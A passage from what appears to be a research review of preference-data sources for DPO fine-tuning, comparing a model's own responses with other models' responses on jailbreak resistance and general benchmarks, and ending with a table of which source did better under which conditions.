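| Best from all 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 22.2% | 36.3% |
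| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 14.3% | 54.2% |

A reward model picked the best and worst responses in the last three rows. By GPT-4o's judgement, each of the six models was safest after training on its own responses. In parallel runs on UltraFeedback prompts, the source of the responses made little difference to scores on general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues blame superficial cues. When GPT-4o's responses were always the preferred ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate preferred from rejected responses nearly perfectly. They tried to find the cue by matching the average length of the two sides, by removing formatting marks, and by keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores. The attack success rate was 51% without these controls and 49%, 60% and 53% with them, respectively. With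 100 test prompts, the standard error of each figure is about five points, so none of the controls clearly helped.

Part of the result has a simpler explanation. These models had already had safety fine-tuning, so some of their own responses were probably proper refusals. The first three methods label the model's own response as the loser without checking it, which would train the model away from those refusals. A reward model would be more likely to mark a good refusal as the winner. This could account for much of the drop from about 55% to 22% when a reward model chose from a pool that still included GPT-4o and the larger models. The model's own responses did better than the full pool when GPT-4o judged the results, but worse on the keyword test. GPT-4o's judgement is probably the better measure, since harmless answers don't always contain a stock refusal, but the advantage of the model's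 own responses is less secure than the first column suggests.

The main evidence against a general source shortcut comes from Geng and colleagues, whose recipe should be especially vulnerable to one. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every preferred response and the 1.5B model wrote every rejected one, yet Tülu improved by 6.2 points. They also had GPT-4o relabel the same pairs, and it disagreed with the size-based labels about 20% of the time, so the source no longer perfectly predicted the label. If Tülu had mostly been learning to recognise the 3B model, the new labels should have helped, but the average was slightly lower with them (62.9 versus 63.4).

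The two results may be compatible. Geng and colleagues' two sources come from the same model family, so they probably share many stylistic habits and are more likely to differ in quality. GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter model, by contrast, differ in many ways unrelated to safety. In the speech experiments by Vu and colleagues, too, every preferred response came from one kind of source and every rejected one from the model itself. DPO did harm when the preferred responses were human recordings but mostly helped when they came from another speech model.

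Developers can also create contrast between preferred and rejected responses without a second model. Lambert describes prompting the same model twice, once with an exact constraint, such as starting each sentence with the letter g, and once without it. The response to the constrained prompt is treated as the preferred one.

### Where each source has done better

| Conditions | Better source | Evidence |
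|---|---|---|
| The labeller prefers the model's responses to the dataset's | The model itself | Llama-3-8B-Instruct in both rounds, and Zephyr after UltraFeedback, in the DPO runs by Sun and colleagues |
| The labeller clearly prefers the dataset's responses | A varied pool of other models | First rounds of Zephyr and Qwen2.5-1.5B in the same study |
| Strong generators write responses that are too alike | Models of clearly different ability | Geng and colleagues; *Olmo 3* |
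| Both sources are available, and either can win a comparison | A mixture | *SIMPLEMIX*; *AIR* |
| The aim is resistance to jailbreaks, and a reward model ranks the responses | The model itself, by GPT-4o's judgement | Wang and colleagues |

Several of the earlier experiments that favoured a model's own samples also began with a model that could already write responses like the good ones in the dataset. The DeepMind team had fine-tuned its starting model on both responses of every pair, and the safety runs by Xu and colleagues started from a model fine-tuned on safe responses. Zephyr could not yet write responses like the good ones in its dataset when its first round began. After a round on UltraFeedback it could, and its own responses then became the better source of training data.
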